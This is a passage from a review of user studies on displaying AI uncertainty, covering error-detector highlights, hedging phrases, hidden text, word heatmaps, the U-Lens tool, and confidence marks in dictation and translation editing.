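Highlights cut overreliance by 18 points (p = 0.01). They also cut the use of correct advice by 14 points, though that drop could be due to chance (p = 0.1). People seem to have become warier of the advice in general without getting much better at telling good advice from bad, and their final answers were no more accurate. They also rated highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than advice without highlights.

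The reminder was the same sentence under every answer, so it didn't show which answers were doubtful. Yet it was the only display that significantly improved the ratio of good switches to bad ones (p = 0.04). It had no such effect on the bean estimates. Highlights didn't help there either, and mainly made people less willing to adopt good advice in full.

Raw token probabilities did poorly here, but the test was harsh. Bo and colleagues manipulated GPT-4o's recommendations to get enough wrong advice, and the probabilities of a model arguing for an assigned answer may contain less information than those of a model making its own mistake. Asking again had helped people in the car study, but participants in this one could not do so. A fair test would use a model's natural errors and let people look things up, and neither of these experiments did both.

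### Highlights from an error detector

Many companies use chatbots that retrieve relevant passages and then write an answer from them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A language model can then compare the answer with these passages and label each sentence as supported or unsupported. Highlights based on these labels come from an error detector rather than from token probabilities. They show how well a sentence fits a source, which is closer to what a reader wants to know, but they only work when there is a source to compare with.

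Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, used GPT-5 as the detector and varied how much the display revealed. They had GPT-5 write documents about a fictional company, so that nobody could answer questions about them from memory. GPT-5 also wrote answers to those questions, and most of the answers had errors planted in them. Some planted sentences contradicted the source, such as one that called a central hub the exception for connecting networks when the documents made it the standard. Others added claims the documents didn't mention, such as a plan to phase out the alternative to that hub.

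Twelve annotators each read 80 answers, 20 with each of four displays, for a total of 960 trials. They had five minutes per answer to complete three multiple-choice questions about what the documents said, and could open the documents at any time. The first display had no highlights. The second marked every suspect sentence in one colour, and the third used different colours for contradictions and unsupported claims. The fourth added a short explanation of each flag, with the relevant passage from the source.

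| | No highlights | One colour | Colours by error type | Colours and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz accuracy, all questions | 0.781 | 0.844 | 0.875 | 0.869 |
| Questions about contradictions | 0.701 | 0.800 | 0.850 | 0.826 |
| Questions about unsupported claims | 0.721 | 0.800 | 0.812 | 0.824 |
| Questions about correct text | 0.899 | 0.912 | 0.929 | 0.933 |
| Documents opened, per 20 answers | 9.3 | 10.8 | 12.3 | 9.1 |
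| Seconds per answer finished in time | 153 | 153 | 162 | 166 |

Marking the suspect sentences in one colour clearly helped (p = 0.002). The gain from also separating the error types could be chance (p = 0.17), and adding explanations made no measurable difference (p = 0.84). Most of the improvement was on questions about the planted errors, where a highlight should help. On questions about the correct text, people did nearly as well without highlights.

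The detector flagged all 104 sentences with planted errors and only 19 of the 501 correct ones, so about 85% of the highlights marked actual errors, compared with 14% for the hypothetical highlighter in the earlier 500-word example. But GPT-5 both wrote the errors and served as the detector, and planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones.

Results on a larger collection of human-marked errors suggest that detectors find most errors but mark their location imprecisely. In *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a detector that prompts a language model flagged text overlapping 7,542 of 10,066 marked passages, or 75%. GPT-5.4 classified 64% of the misses as mistakes by the human labellers, and leaving those out would raise the share found to about 89%. On average, flags that were too long included 23 extra words, and flags that were too short left out 31. A reader may therefore have to search a whole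 sentence or two for the mistake.

### What people like and what helps them

At the end of the experiment, Kamei and colleagues asked the annotators to rank the displays by usefulness. The annotators tended to rank a display higher the more it revealed, with explanations at the top. However, they scored about as well on the quiz with explanations as with any other display, including colours alone. The mismatch is modest, because explanations didn't noticeably lower scores and a ranking doesn't show how strong a preference is. Still, a designer who relied on the rankings would have added explanations and credited them with a benefit that the quiz didn't detect.

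Convenience may account for some of the preference. Several annotators said the explanations saved them effort or served as extracts from the source. Annotators opened the documents about nine times per 20 answers with explanations and twelve times with colours alone, though the evidence for this difference is weak (p = 0.06). Skipping the documents does little harm when the detector is nearly always right, but a person who no longer opens them is unlikely to notice when an explanation is wrong.

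Other experiments have found that explanations can make errors harder to catch. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people were worse at spotting wrong AI answers when they also saw the model's reasoning, a summary of it or an explanation written afterwards. Showing the answer's merits and faults together reduced this false trust. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checking answers against documents relied more on the AI, and missed errors, when a language model's explanation came with the answer. Those explanations mostly gave reasons to believe the answer, whereas the ones Kamei and colleagues showed gave reasons to doubt a sentence, which may be why they did no visible harm.

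In a much larger study, *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users. For legal matters, 77% thought it important to know when the chatbot isn't confident, and 59% did even for everyday questions such as recipes. The researchers then showed 5,151 people a single chatbot answer each, most with an indicator of confidence or sources, and asked how accurate it seemed. Answers marked as high confidence averaged 3.77 out of 5, and those marked as low confidence averaged 3.62. The indicators covered a whole answer and came without any task to perform, so the study doesn't measure whether highlights help people find errors, but it suggests that a general statement of confidence barely changes how accurate people think an answer is.

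Part of the trouble may be that people disagree about what confidence means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight users and heard a percentage explained as the chance that the answer was right, the share of the answer that was right, or the share that came from the cited source. One person took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer, so an indicator meant to guide checking gave that person a reason to skip it.

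Users' preferences can be just as poor a guide to how well highlights help them judge facts. *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), by researchers at IBM, compared several ways of marking how factual an answer is, including colouring only the low-scoring parts and colouring every part on a scale from red to green. Participants preferred and trusted the version that coloured every part, but they were rating designs. When two of the same researchers later measured how well people judge facts with highlighted text, the results were much less encouraging.

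### When the highlight is wrong

In the experiments with cars and company documents, people mostly saw correct highlights. After their main experiment, Kamei and colleagues tested incorrect ones. The same 12 annotators read 20 new answers highlighted in different colours by error type, and the researchers had flipped the detector's labels in 10 of them. Quiz accuracy was 0.786 on the answers with flipped labels and 0.900 on the others (p = 0.04).

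That is a large loss, but the test was exploratory and the loss may have other causes. The researchers didn't show the same answers with both correct and flipped labels, so the ten with flipped labels may have been harder. Everyone also did this part last, when they were practised but perhaps tired. The score of 0.786 is close to the 0.781 that people reached with no highlights in the main experiment. If the two sets of answers were equally hard, which nobody checked, wrong labels cancelled the benefit of highlighting but left people no worse than they would have been without it.

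The flipped labels also mixed two kinds of mistake that probably affect readers differently: false alarms, where correct text is marked, and misses, where an error is left unmarked. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) reviews research on automated warning systems, which has often found that false alarms harm people's performance and trust more than misses do. It also cites a case where a detector's mistakes lowered people's performance but not their trust in it. A highlighter could likewise make its users less accurate without their complaining.

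Failing to flag an error may be worse if the display also marks it as reliable. When Warren and colleagues told participants whether the answer they had seen was correct, trust fell furthest among those who had seen a wrong answer marked as high confidence. A wrong number highlighted in green is a similar case. This is an argument for highlighting only the doubtful figures, especially as the red-only display in the car study did nearly as well as the red-and-green one. But no one has yet compared the two schemes using a signal with realistic errors.

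### Removing doubtful text instead

Some programmers in the Codex study wondered why the AI was showing them its likely mistakes at all. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) took up that objection and tested whether software should hide doubtful text instead of marking it.

In one study, 148 IBM employees were given ChatGPT-written biographies of little-known people, in which 43% of the facts were wrong. Each participant read four of these in one of five versions. The first was unmarked, the second showed wrong facts in orange, the third showed right facts in blue, and the fourth replaced wrong facts with "[..]". The fifth made wrong facts vaguer, for example by changing "moved to Paris in 1950" to a move to another country in the 1950s. After each biography, participants judged whether one statement about the person was correct, and they could open the Wikipedia article to check.

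| Version | Correct judgments | Trust in the system (1 to 5) | Opened Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 78% | 3.22 | 58% |
| Wrong facts in orange | 66% | 3.23 | 37% |
| Right facts in blue | 78% | 3.31 | 60% |
| Wrong facts removed | 86% | 3.87 | 59% |
| Wrong facts made vague | 90% | 3.87 | 56% |

People made significantly better judgments when the wrong facts were removed or made vague than when they were highlighted in orange. Neither change led to significantly better judgments than unmarked text, although people trusted both versions more. The apparent drop from 78% with unmarked text to 66% with orange highlights wasn't significant either.

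It is still surprising that orange highlights didn't help, because they were never wrong. Human annotators had checked every fact beforehand, so a reader who rejected the orange facts and accepted the rest would have got almost every judgment right. One possible reason is that too much was highlighted. More than two in five facts were orange, while the car study had marked a few numbers that decided the answer. People with orange highlights may also have checked less. Fewer of them opened Wikipedia, but that difference could also be chance (p = 0.20).

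Hiding false claims worked without any effort from readers, because they no longer saw the claims and had no reason to believe them. But the conditions were ideal, since the labels were correct and the researchers edited the vague sentences by hand to make sure they were true. Automating this is difficult because it requires an estimate of how wrong the original claim was. For example, "another country in the 1950s" is true only if the person did move abroad in that decade.

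With a real detector, some of the hidden text would be true. A reader loses a little time checking a true sentence that is highlighted, but can't recover one that the software deletes. Readers also usually can't fill the gap themselves, as a programmer can when a suggested line of code has a blank. The simulation by Yona and colleagues showed that this loss can be large.

Hiding errors also makes an unreliable model look reliable. Participants gave the highest trust ratings to versions that hid errors, even though 43% of the system's original text was wrong. That trust is reasonable if the filter catches every error, but readers will have less reason to suspect any it misses. Do and Geyer say their findings don't apply to flawed systems or to high-stakes decisions that need human checking. As a compromise, they suggest hiding doubtful passages until the reader moves the mouse over the gap,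 but they haven't tested this.

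## Medical answers with uncertainty shown by answer, step or word

Coloured numbers helped people choose a car partly because the right choice depended on one or two figures. Most answers don't depend on so few details. A reply to a medical question may contain two paragraphs of claims and reasons, so a designer who wants to show uncertainty has to decide how much text each score should cover. A single score for the whole answer is easy to read but doesn't show which part is uncertain. Scoring every word shows this, but gives the reader more than a hundred scores to interpret.

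In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested both of these and a display that scores each step of the reasoning.

### Three displays of the same answers

The participants were 192 Americans recruited online, nearly all with a university degree and none in medical jobs. They answered eight hard yes-or-no questions with the help of answers that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, had generated in advance. Four of the AI's answers were wrong. One was that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved spironolactone for acne, which it hasn't. Another reversed the order of two approvals for the drug dupilumab and included a long explanation of why regulators had supposedly chosen that order. Each answer came with links to sources, and participants could search Google from the same page.

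Participants were split into four groups of 48. All of them saw the same answers, one group without any sign of uncertainty and the others with one of these displays:

| Display | What each score covers | Where the score comes from | What the reader sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | The whole answer | The model's own estimate, from 0 to 100% | A partly red bar |
| Step scores | The main claim and each argument for or against it | The model's own estimates, adjusted by a formula | A diagram of linked boxes |
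| Word heatmap | One word | Token probabilities | Red shading, darker for less certain words |

Only the heatmap used token probabilities. For the other two, the researchers asked the model how uncertain it was. This method had produced the worst-calibrated scores in the multiple-choice comparison by Terranova and colleagues. Readers could point at a word in the heatmap to see its exact score, or move a slider so that only words above a chosen level stayed red.

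The displays therefore differed in where their scores came from and how they looked, as well as in how much text each score covered. Villavicencio and colleagues argue that this is realistic, because each level of detail calls for its own method. They also checked that the three displays of an answer didn't plainly contradict one another. But if one display works better than another, the experiment can't show whether the level of detail is the reason.

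### Averaging tokens into words

To get one score per word, the software averaged the logprobs of the word's tokens and converted the result into an uncertainty:

$$u = 1 - \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\ln p_k\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the word and $p_k$ is the probability of token $k$. A word made of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.99 has logprobs of −0.105, −0.693 and −0.010, which average −0.27. Since $\exp(-0.27)$ is about 0.76, the word gets an uncertainty of 0.24. It would stay unmarked if the reader had set the slider to 25%, even though the middle token had a probability of only 0.5.

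Multiplying the three probabilities instead gives 0.45, the chance that the model would write this exact word at this point. By that measure the uncertainty is 0.55, more than twice as high. Multiplication has a drawback too, because it makes words look more uncertain just for having more tokens. A ten-token word with a probability of 0.95 for each token would get an uncertainty of 0.40, while averaging gives it 0.05.

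Averaging is riskiest for names, such as drug names, because most of the doubt may fall on the first token, after which the rest of the spelling is nearly certain. If the first of five tokens has a probability of 0.3 and the others have 0.99, the name's uncertainty is only 0.22. Using the word's lowest token probability would avoid this, but a single improbable token could then turn a harmless word red.

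But averaging can't be the only weakness. The error in the dupilumab answer was the word "after", which should have been "before". Common words like these are usually single tokens, which averaging leaves unchanged.

### More agreement, but no more right answers

| | No display | Single score | Step scores | Word heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
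| Agreed when the AI was right | 82.7% | 76.6% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Agreed when the AI was wrong | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| Final answers correct | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

The heatmap made people agree with the AI more often (p ≤ 0.05), even though it showed uncertainty. None of the displays changed accuracy significantly.

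The figures here come from the paper's text, and some differ from those in its table. In the table, agreement with wrong answers rises from 47.2% without a display to 58.3% with the heatmap. That is an 11-point increase in overreliance, compared with about 6 points in the text.

According to the figures in the text, the heatmap raised agreement with right and wrong answers by almost the same amount. Half of the AI's answers were wrong, so the gains and losses in accuracy cancelled out. If the AI had been right nine times in ten, the same changes would have raised people's accuracy by about 5 points, but people would still have been more likely to accept any given error. The researchers found no significant interaction, which means there was no clear evidence that a display affected agreement with right answers differently from agreement with wrong ones. Each group had 48 people, and each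 person saw four wrong answers from the AI, so the study could easily have missed such a difference.

The rise in overall agreement is also not very certain. Villavicencio and colleagues compared three displays with the baseline on ten measures per question. Of these thirty comparisons, one or two should reach significance by chance. Six did, so chance is unlikely to explain them all. But the effect on agreement was modest and needs to be replicated before anyone concludes that heatmaps cause overreliance.

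### Step scores in place of checking

Step scores left agreement unchanged but made people check less. Link clicks fell from 0.557 per question to 0.318, and web searches from 0.342 to 0.247. The paper describes these figures as shares of questions, but one interval for link clicks in its table runs past 100%, so some of them may be average numbers of clicks. People with step scores said they had based their answer on the AI 74% of the time, compared with 68% for people without them. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram as a kind of internal check instead of consulting outside sources.

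People with step scores searched the web on 34% of the questions the AI got wrong and 16% of those it got right. People without a display searched on 34% of questions on average, with no significant difference between those the AI got right and wrong. So the diagram may have reduced searches mostly when the AI was right, as a good error cue should.

Even so, their final answers were no better, perhaps partly because checking was hard. One participant reported verifying answers carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half of them right. Some of the AI's links were broken or irrelevant, which would explain why clicking on fewer of them did no measurable harm. Clicking on fewer links could be harmful if the sources were good.

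### Why a heatmap might reassure

Villavicencio and colleagues propose that word-level cues give "local reassurance", which makes people more willing to accept the whole answer. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits how the scores work.

In the dupilumab answer, the error is in the word "after", and most of the text that follows supports it. As with the Ruby code, the words that follow from the error may be highly probable, so they would look pale. The reader would then see at most one word marked as doubtful, in a long explanation that looks confident. Some programmers in the Codex study assumed that unmarked code was correct.

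The red words could also falsely reassure people. A reader who inspects several and finds only harmless choices of phrase may think the answer has passed a check, even though none of those words affected whether it was true.

People were about as confident in the AI's answers with the heatmap (3.62 out of 5) as without a display (3.58), which doesn't fit this account well. Perhaps the heatmap distracted some readers from judging the argument, since several called it visual noise, though others found it a useful guide to what needed checking. Showing some people a uniformly pale heatmap would help to separate these explanations. If agreement still rose, the reassuring look would be enough to cause it.

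### A useful score that people didn't use

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that accuracy didn't improve because models are often overconfident and the questions were hard. Overconfidence doesn't convincingly explain the result for the single score. The four wrong answers had uncertainties of 87%, 75%, 55% and 42%, and three of the right ones had 52%, 21% and 7%. If each wrong answer is paired with each of these right ones, the wrong answer has the higher uncertainty in 11 of the 12 pairs, an AUROC of 0.92. Someone who rejected every answer with an uncertainty above 50% would have got five of these seven questions right.

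Seven answers are far too few to show that the model's uncertainty estimates are generally this good. The estimates were informative here, but people who saw them got only 61.7% of the questions right, slightly fewer than people who saw no score. An uncertainty of 87% on a yes-or-no question implies that the opposite answer is much more likely, but few readers will infer this if they don't know what the number measures. Some participants complained that they didn't understand how the system had arrived at the score. Participants also had no record of how often answers with a given score had turned out wrong.

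The display lowered people's average confidence in their own final answers from 4.25 out of 5 to 4.09 with the single score and 3.96 with step scores. Some loss of confidence was reasonable given how often they were wrong, but it didn't lead them to better answers.

### Hedges in the answer's own words

Plain words had done better in an earlier experiment. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested 404 people on the same eight questions, and the AI was wrong on the same four. The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, an AI search tool. One group saw the answers unchanged. In two other groups, half of the answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems like") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). A fourth group got no AI answers and mostly searched the web.

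| | Plain AI answers | First-person hedges | General hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Final answers correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy. General hedges did the same, but not significantly. When asked why the system had expressed uncertainty, 21% of people who saw first-person hedges pointed to the system's limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw general hedges. The second group more often blamed a difficult question or conflicting sources, which may seem like weaker reasons to doubt the answer.

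Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a right answer was as likely to have one as a wrong answer. Like the reminder to verify in the study by Bo and colleagues, the hedges worked by sending people to other sources. In the first-person group, 34% of responses drew on the person's own web search when the AI's answer was hedged, compared with 23% when it wasn't. Searching was a good idea because the AI was right only half the time, while people working without it were right 74% of the time.

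With a better model, hedging at random would make people less accurate. In the first-person group, people answered 52.0% of questions correctly when the AI was wrong and hedged, and 43.6% when it was wrong and didn't. When the AI was right, hedging lowered their accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2%. A random hedge gained 8.4 points on wrong answers and lost 3.0 on right ones, so it would raise overall accuracy only if more than about 26% of the AI's answers were wrong. For general hedges, the threshold is about 43%. These estimates are rough because they come from an exploratory analysis, but any warning that doesn't track errors will improve overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong often enough.

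Even when a wrong answer had no hedge, people in the first-person group were misled less often than those in the group that never saw a hedge, whose accuracy on those questions was 33.0%. Seeing the system express uncertainty a few times may have made them warier of everything it wrote. They were also less willing to rely on it, with an average rating of 2.91 out of 5 compared with 3.25.

Although the two experiments shared questions, they are not comparable enough to show that words work better than scores or colours, because the AI answers differed. The appendix by Kim and colleagues shows that some of Copilot's answers contradicted themselves. One denied that Benadryl contains more antihistamine than the nasal spray Rhinocort, then explained that Benadryl contains an antihistamine and Rhinocort a steroid. GPT-4o-mini's answer made the same mistake but supported it with the claim that Rhinocort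 has stronger antihistamine effects. A reader made suspicious by a hedge could find the flaw more easily in the Copilot answer.

People in the later study were also more sceptical from the start. Without any sign of uncertainty, they accepted about 52% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 67% in the earlier study, so there was less overreliance to remove. The hedge was also hard to miss because it replaced the "Yes" or "No" that opened the plain answers, whereas the single score was a separate item that readers could ignore.

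The choice of phrase also matters a good deal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that 4% of people relied on the answer after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". These differences are much larger than those in the medical experiment, where an explanation and links followed each hedge. A model's false claim of certainty could therefore do more harm than a badly coloured word.

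### From a warning to something to check

Readers still have to interpret and check a low score or a word marked as doubtful. Someone who sees "after" in red has to realise that the order of two approvals is in question, decide whether it matters and find the dates. Mei, Liu and colleagues (July 2026) write in *U-Lens* that "seeing uncertainty is not the same as managing it." They designed their tool to help with each of these steps.

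The researchers first asked 12 people to mark anything doubtful in AI-written biographies, histories and scientific explanations. People marked single words, dates, whole sentences, longer passages and contradictions. One reader asked how an object could have been first detected in 1968 if people had already observed it in 1054. Each date might look fine by itself, so a display that scores words separately could miss the conflict.

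U-Lens therefore looks for doubtful passages of different lengths, and for parts that don't fit together. It highlights them in the answer and lists them beside it, with the ones most worth checking at the top. Clicking one opens a card that explains what might be wrong and suggests what to do, such as looking up a date or asking the model to clarify a term. The reader can ask for more or less detail, or hide lower-ranked items.

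A small statistical model ranks words, sentences and passages using token probabilities and related signals. Mei and colleagues trained and tested it on 7,059 pieces of text from 150 answers by Qwen3-8B, a small open model. GPT-5.4 had labelled the pieces with the help of web searches. The statistical model considers the most doubtful token in a piece as well as averages over all its tokens, so a very uncertain token in the middle of a word still affects the ranking, whereas the heatmap can hide it. On answers not used for training, the ranking had an AUROC of 0.73, though only 0.65 for whole sentences. For contradictions, the tool relies on the confidence of a language model that searches for them.

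In the main experiment, 18 people each checked two long answers before passing them on to an imaginary teammate, with a limit of five checks per answer. They used U-Lens for one answer. For the other, they used a simple display that labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support, based on scores from the same statistical model.

| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on text without errors, out of five | 1.75 | 0.13 |
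| Minutes for the whole task | 28.8 | 22.3 |
| Correct judgments about the checked text | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Quality of the note to the teammate (0 to 5) | 2.75 | 3.59 |

U-Lens almost eliminated wasted checks (p < 0.001). People also finished sooner and wrote better notes about what they had checked and what remained uncertain (both p < 0.05). They found the work less demanding, and 16 of the 18 said they used the ranking and highlights to decide where to look first. Several found that the sentence labels marked too much text and left them to choose among the marked sentences.

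The difference in correct judgments was not significant. People using U-Lens scored 72.5%, which is less impressive than it looks because nearly everything they checked contained an error, so calling every item wrong would have scored about 97%. They failed to recognise more than a quarter of the errors even after the tool had led them there and they had checked. In the medical study, too, some people checked their answers and still got them wrong.

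The test also favoured any tool that flags errors. Mei and colleagues excluded answers that were nearly flawless, and about two thirds of the checks were of real errors even with the plain sentence labels. With a stronger model, more of the items on the list would be false alarms. The experiment can't separate the benefit of the ranking from that of the explanations or the finer highlights, and it had no group that worked without any display.

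People still often decided for themselves how to check. They followed the tool's main suggestion in 43 of 90 checks, and many preferred to go straight to Wikipedia for a simple fact. Ten of the 18 participants said the advice helped them phrase a question or know what to look for on a page, which marking a word in red can't do.

Thirteen people said the tool had drawn their attention to details they would otherwise have taken for granted, such as a person's birthplace. But six worried that it broke up their reading or narrowed their view. One admitted not reading the unmarked text very carefully, and another said there was "no way" they would verify an error that the tool had left unmarked. A reader with only five checks has to skip most of the text anyway, and U-Lens helps them decide faster what to skip. In everyday use, with no limit on checks, readers who still skipped the unmarked text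 would be unlikely to catch any error the tool had missed.

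## Marking doubtful words for professional translators

Some people who used U-Lens paid less attention to the text it left unmarked. Professional translators can't do this, because they are responsible for every sentence they deliver. They also have the source text beside the translation and the skill to judge whether a marked word is wrong, so highlights should be more likely to help them than to help readers of medical answers.

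An early test of the idea used dictation software, which writes a misheard word as neatly as a correct one.

### Underlined words in dictated text

In *On the Benefits of Confidence Visualization in Speech Recognition* (2008), Vertanen and Kristensson had 16 people each read out 40 paragraphs of about 20 words. The software then hid the original and showed its transcript, in which about one word in twelve was wrong. For half of the paragraphs, it underlined doubtful words in red, using a stronger red for lower confidence. Participants clicked on every mistake they noticed, and the software corrected it at once, so the experiment measured how well people find errors, separately from how fast they fix them.

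For each stretch of sound, the recogniser assigns probabilities to competing words and to the speaker having said nothing, so the software could underline a gap where it might have dropped a word. Most highlighting tools can't do this.

| Errors found | No underlining | Underlining |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | 81% | 84% |
| Errors with low enough confidence for a visible underline | 81% | 92% |
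| All other errors | 82% | 71% |

The overall gain could easily be chance (p = 0.39), and people were no faster. But they found significantly more of the errors that the software underlined (p = 0.001). They seem to have found fewer of the errors it didn't underline, though the evidence is weaker (p = 0.085). Vertanen and Kristensson suggest that people trusted the underlining and stopped checking the other words.

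The gain and the loss are both 11 points, so underlining helps overall only if it covers more than half of the errors. The averages imply that it covered about 60% here, for a net gain of two or three points. Vertanen and Kristensson concluded that a more accurate confidence score would probably help people find more errors overall.

Speech recognition has improved greatly since then, but its confidence scores still miss many errors. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, tested nine recent recognisers on 90 English recordings. They used the best cut-off for each transcript, which nobody could know before correcting it. Even so, the marks caught only 36% to 64% of the wrong words, depending on the recogniser, and about half of the marks were false alarms. Because most words were right,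 the marks performed this poorly despite an AUROC of up to 0.87.

Kuhn and colleagues had 36 German speakers correct transcripts while the recording played once. Without highlights, people removed 47% of the errors. They removed 48% when about 4% of the words were highlighted, and 45% when 13% to 21% were. Of the 16 people who commented on the highlights, 10 found them irritating and 7 said they had ignored them after a while.

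### Four versions of the same translation

These highlights were often wrong, so the results don't show whether more accurate ones would help. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *QE4PE* by including highlights based on other translators' edits.

The study involved 42 professionals, half translating from English into Italian and half into Dutch. NLLB, an open translation model with 3.3 billion parameters, first translated the texts, which were medical research abstracts and social media posts. In each language, 12 people edited these translations in the main task. Three others had edited them beforehand to supply the human-based highlights, and six more judged the quality of the results.

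| Version | What it marks |
|---|---|
| No highlights | Nothing |
| Uncertainty highlights | Words for which the translation model's own probabilities were unstable |
| Detector highlights | Words that XCOMET, a model trained on translation errors marked by people, classifies as wrong |
| Consensus highlights | Words that at least two of the three earlier translators had changed |

The highlights covered between 12% and 20% of the text, in two colours for minor and major errors. Each version went to three translators per language, one fast, one average and one slow, based on a trial task. This balances the groups for speed, but they are very small.

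### Ten runs with parts of the model switched off

A low token probability may just mean that a word has good synonyms. Sarti and colleagues therefore measured how much the probability changes when the model is disturbed. They had the model score every token of the finished translation ten times, each time with a different random selection of its parts switched off. This technique is called Monte Carlo dropout. The uncertainty of a token is the variance of its ten logprobs:

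$$u = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\left(\ln p_k - m\right)^2$$

Here $p_k$ is the token's probability in run $k$, and $m$ is the average of the ten logprobs.

Suppose one token has a probability of 0.32 in five runs and 0.28 in the other five, because the model splits its probability among the same few synonyms each time. The variance is 0.0004. Another token has a probability of 0.9 in five runs and 0.3 in the other five, which gives a variance of 0.09. A display of average probability would mark the first token as more doubtful, while a display of variance would mark the second. The reasoning for using variance is that an unstable prediction shows a gap in what the model has learned, whereas a steady split between synonyms does not.

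To choose a signal, Sarti and colleagues tested how well each one ranked the words in the consensus highlights above the other words. They used average precision, which is 1 if all the highlighted words come first and about equal to the share of highlighted words if the ranking is random. The variance scored 0.23 for Italian and 0.31 for Dutch, the detector scored 0.16 and 0.19, and raw token probability scored 0.10 and 0.09.

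The scores for raw token probability look too low, because the consensus highlights cover 15% of the Italian text and 20% of the Dutch, and even a random ranking should do better. A follow-up paper, *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), compared the signals with the edits of individual translators, and most of the gap between the variance and raw token probability disappeared. The variance scored 0.26, raw token probability 0.23 and a random ranking 0.17. The ten extra runs needed for the variance seem to bring only a small improvement.

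### How highlights changed the editing

No type of highlight made translators faster overall. Those who were fast in the trial task stayed fast with every version. The kind of text mattered more. On medical abstracts, two thirds of the translators were slower with highlights than they were in a later task without them, some taking twice as long. On social media posts, two thirds were faster with highlights, some by a factor of three. Sarti and colleagues suggest that translators take a long time to find the right terminology when a medical term is marked, but can quickly fix a clumsy phrase in a post. The later task used different texts, however, and very few of them.

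Highlights were also associated with more editing in Italian but less in Dutch. Translators into Italian changed 12% to 16% of the characters with highlights, compared with 5% without them. Translators into Dutch changed 9% to 11% with highlights and 14% without. Sarti and colleagues think cultural differences may partly explain this.

For Dutch, a simpler explanation is that one of the three translators without highlights edited heavily, changing 19% of the text in the medical abstracts and 32% in the posts. The other two, one fast and one slow, edited about as much as others of similar speed. The Italian result is more consistent, since the translator without highlights edited less than the group average at all three speeds.

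### Finding errors or provoking edits

Translators may change a highlighted word because it is wrong or only because it is highlighted. To separate these two reasons, Sarti and colleagues compared each set of highlights with the edits of the translators who had worked without any, and so couldn't have been influenced by them. If these translators still changed the highlighted text more often than the rest, the highlights must mark text that translators would want to change anyway.

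For Italian, translators who did not see the consensus highlights changed 18% of the text that the highlights marked and 3% of the rest, so the highlights did find problems. Translators who saw the highlights changed 37% of the marked text, about twice as much, so the highlights apparently prompted many additional edits. Some of the increase may come from differences between the groups, because the translators who saw highlights also changed more of the unmarked text, 8% compared with 3%.

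| | Marked text changed by people who saw the marks | Marked text changed by people without highlights | Other text changed by people without highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, consensus | 37% | 18% | 3% |
| Italian, uncertainty | 25% | 11% | 4% |
| Italian, detector | 28% | 14% | 4% |
| Italian, random marks | – | 6% | 5% |
| Dutch, consensus | 26% | 28% | 11% |
| Dutch, uncertainty | 20% | 22% | 12% |
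| Dutch, detector | 24% | 28% | 12% |
| Dutch, random marks | – | 16% | 14% |

Both automatic signals did better than random marks, but translators working without highlights left unchanged at least 72% of the text that these signals marked. These figures somewhat overstate the false alarms because they count characters. If a translator changes "traduttore" to the feminine "traduttrice", only the ending counts as changed, although the highlight covers the whole word.

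In Dutch, seeing the marks hardly affected how much of the marked text people changed, but they changed only 6% to 8% of the unmarked text, compared with 11% or 12% for people without highlights. This resembles the dictation study, where people found fewer of the errors that weren't underlined. But the one heavy editor may also explain the difference.

The test also can't show whether the edits prompted by the marks were improvements. A mark may help a translator find a real error that others missed, as the edit model's highlights probably did for programmers.

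### Errors left after editing

The quality judges marked the remaining errors in a random sample of 148 passages. The table gives the average number per translator, with minor and major errors added together.

| | Italian | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 150 | 134 |
| Edited without highlights | 98 | 101 |
| Edited with uncertainty highlights | 119 | 84 |
| Edited with detector highlights | 99 | 134 |
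| Edited with consensus highlights | 44 | 120 |

No type of highlight reduced errors in both languages. Translators made less than half as many errors in Italian with consensus highlights, but more in Dutch. With uncertainty highlights, they made fewer errors in Dutch but more in Italian. Each number comes from only three translators, so individual skill could account for much of this. The judges' overall quality scores also differed little between the versions.

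Surprisingly, highlights based on the work of professionals didn't help more consistently, perhaps partly because translators disagree about what needs changing. In the follow-up, Sarti and colleagues tested how well one translator's edits predicted another's. The average precision was 0.28, barely above the variance measure's 0.26. A translator who would have left a word alone will see a highlight on it as a false alarm, even if two colleagues changed it.

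### Thirteen planted errors

Planted errors avoid most of this disagreement because they are clearly wrong. Sarti and colleagues put the same 13 serious errors into the Italian and Dutch translations. For instance, they swapped numbers and replaced one enzyme's name with another's. In one abstract, they changed "no significant differences" to "significant differences".

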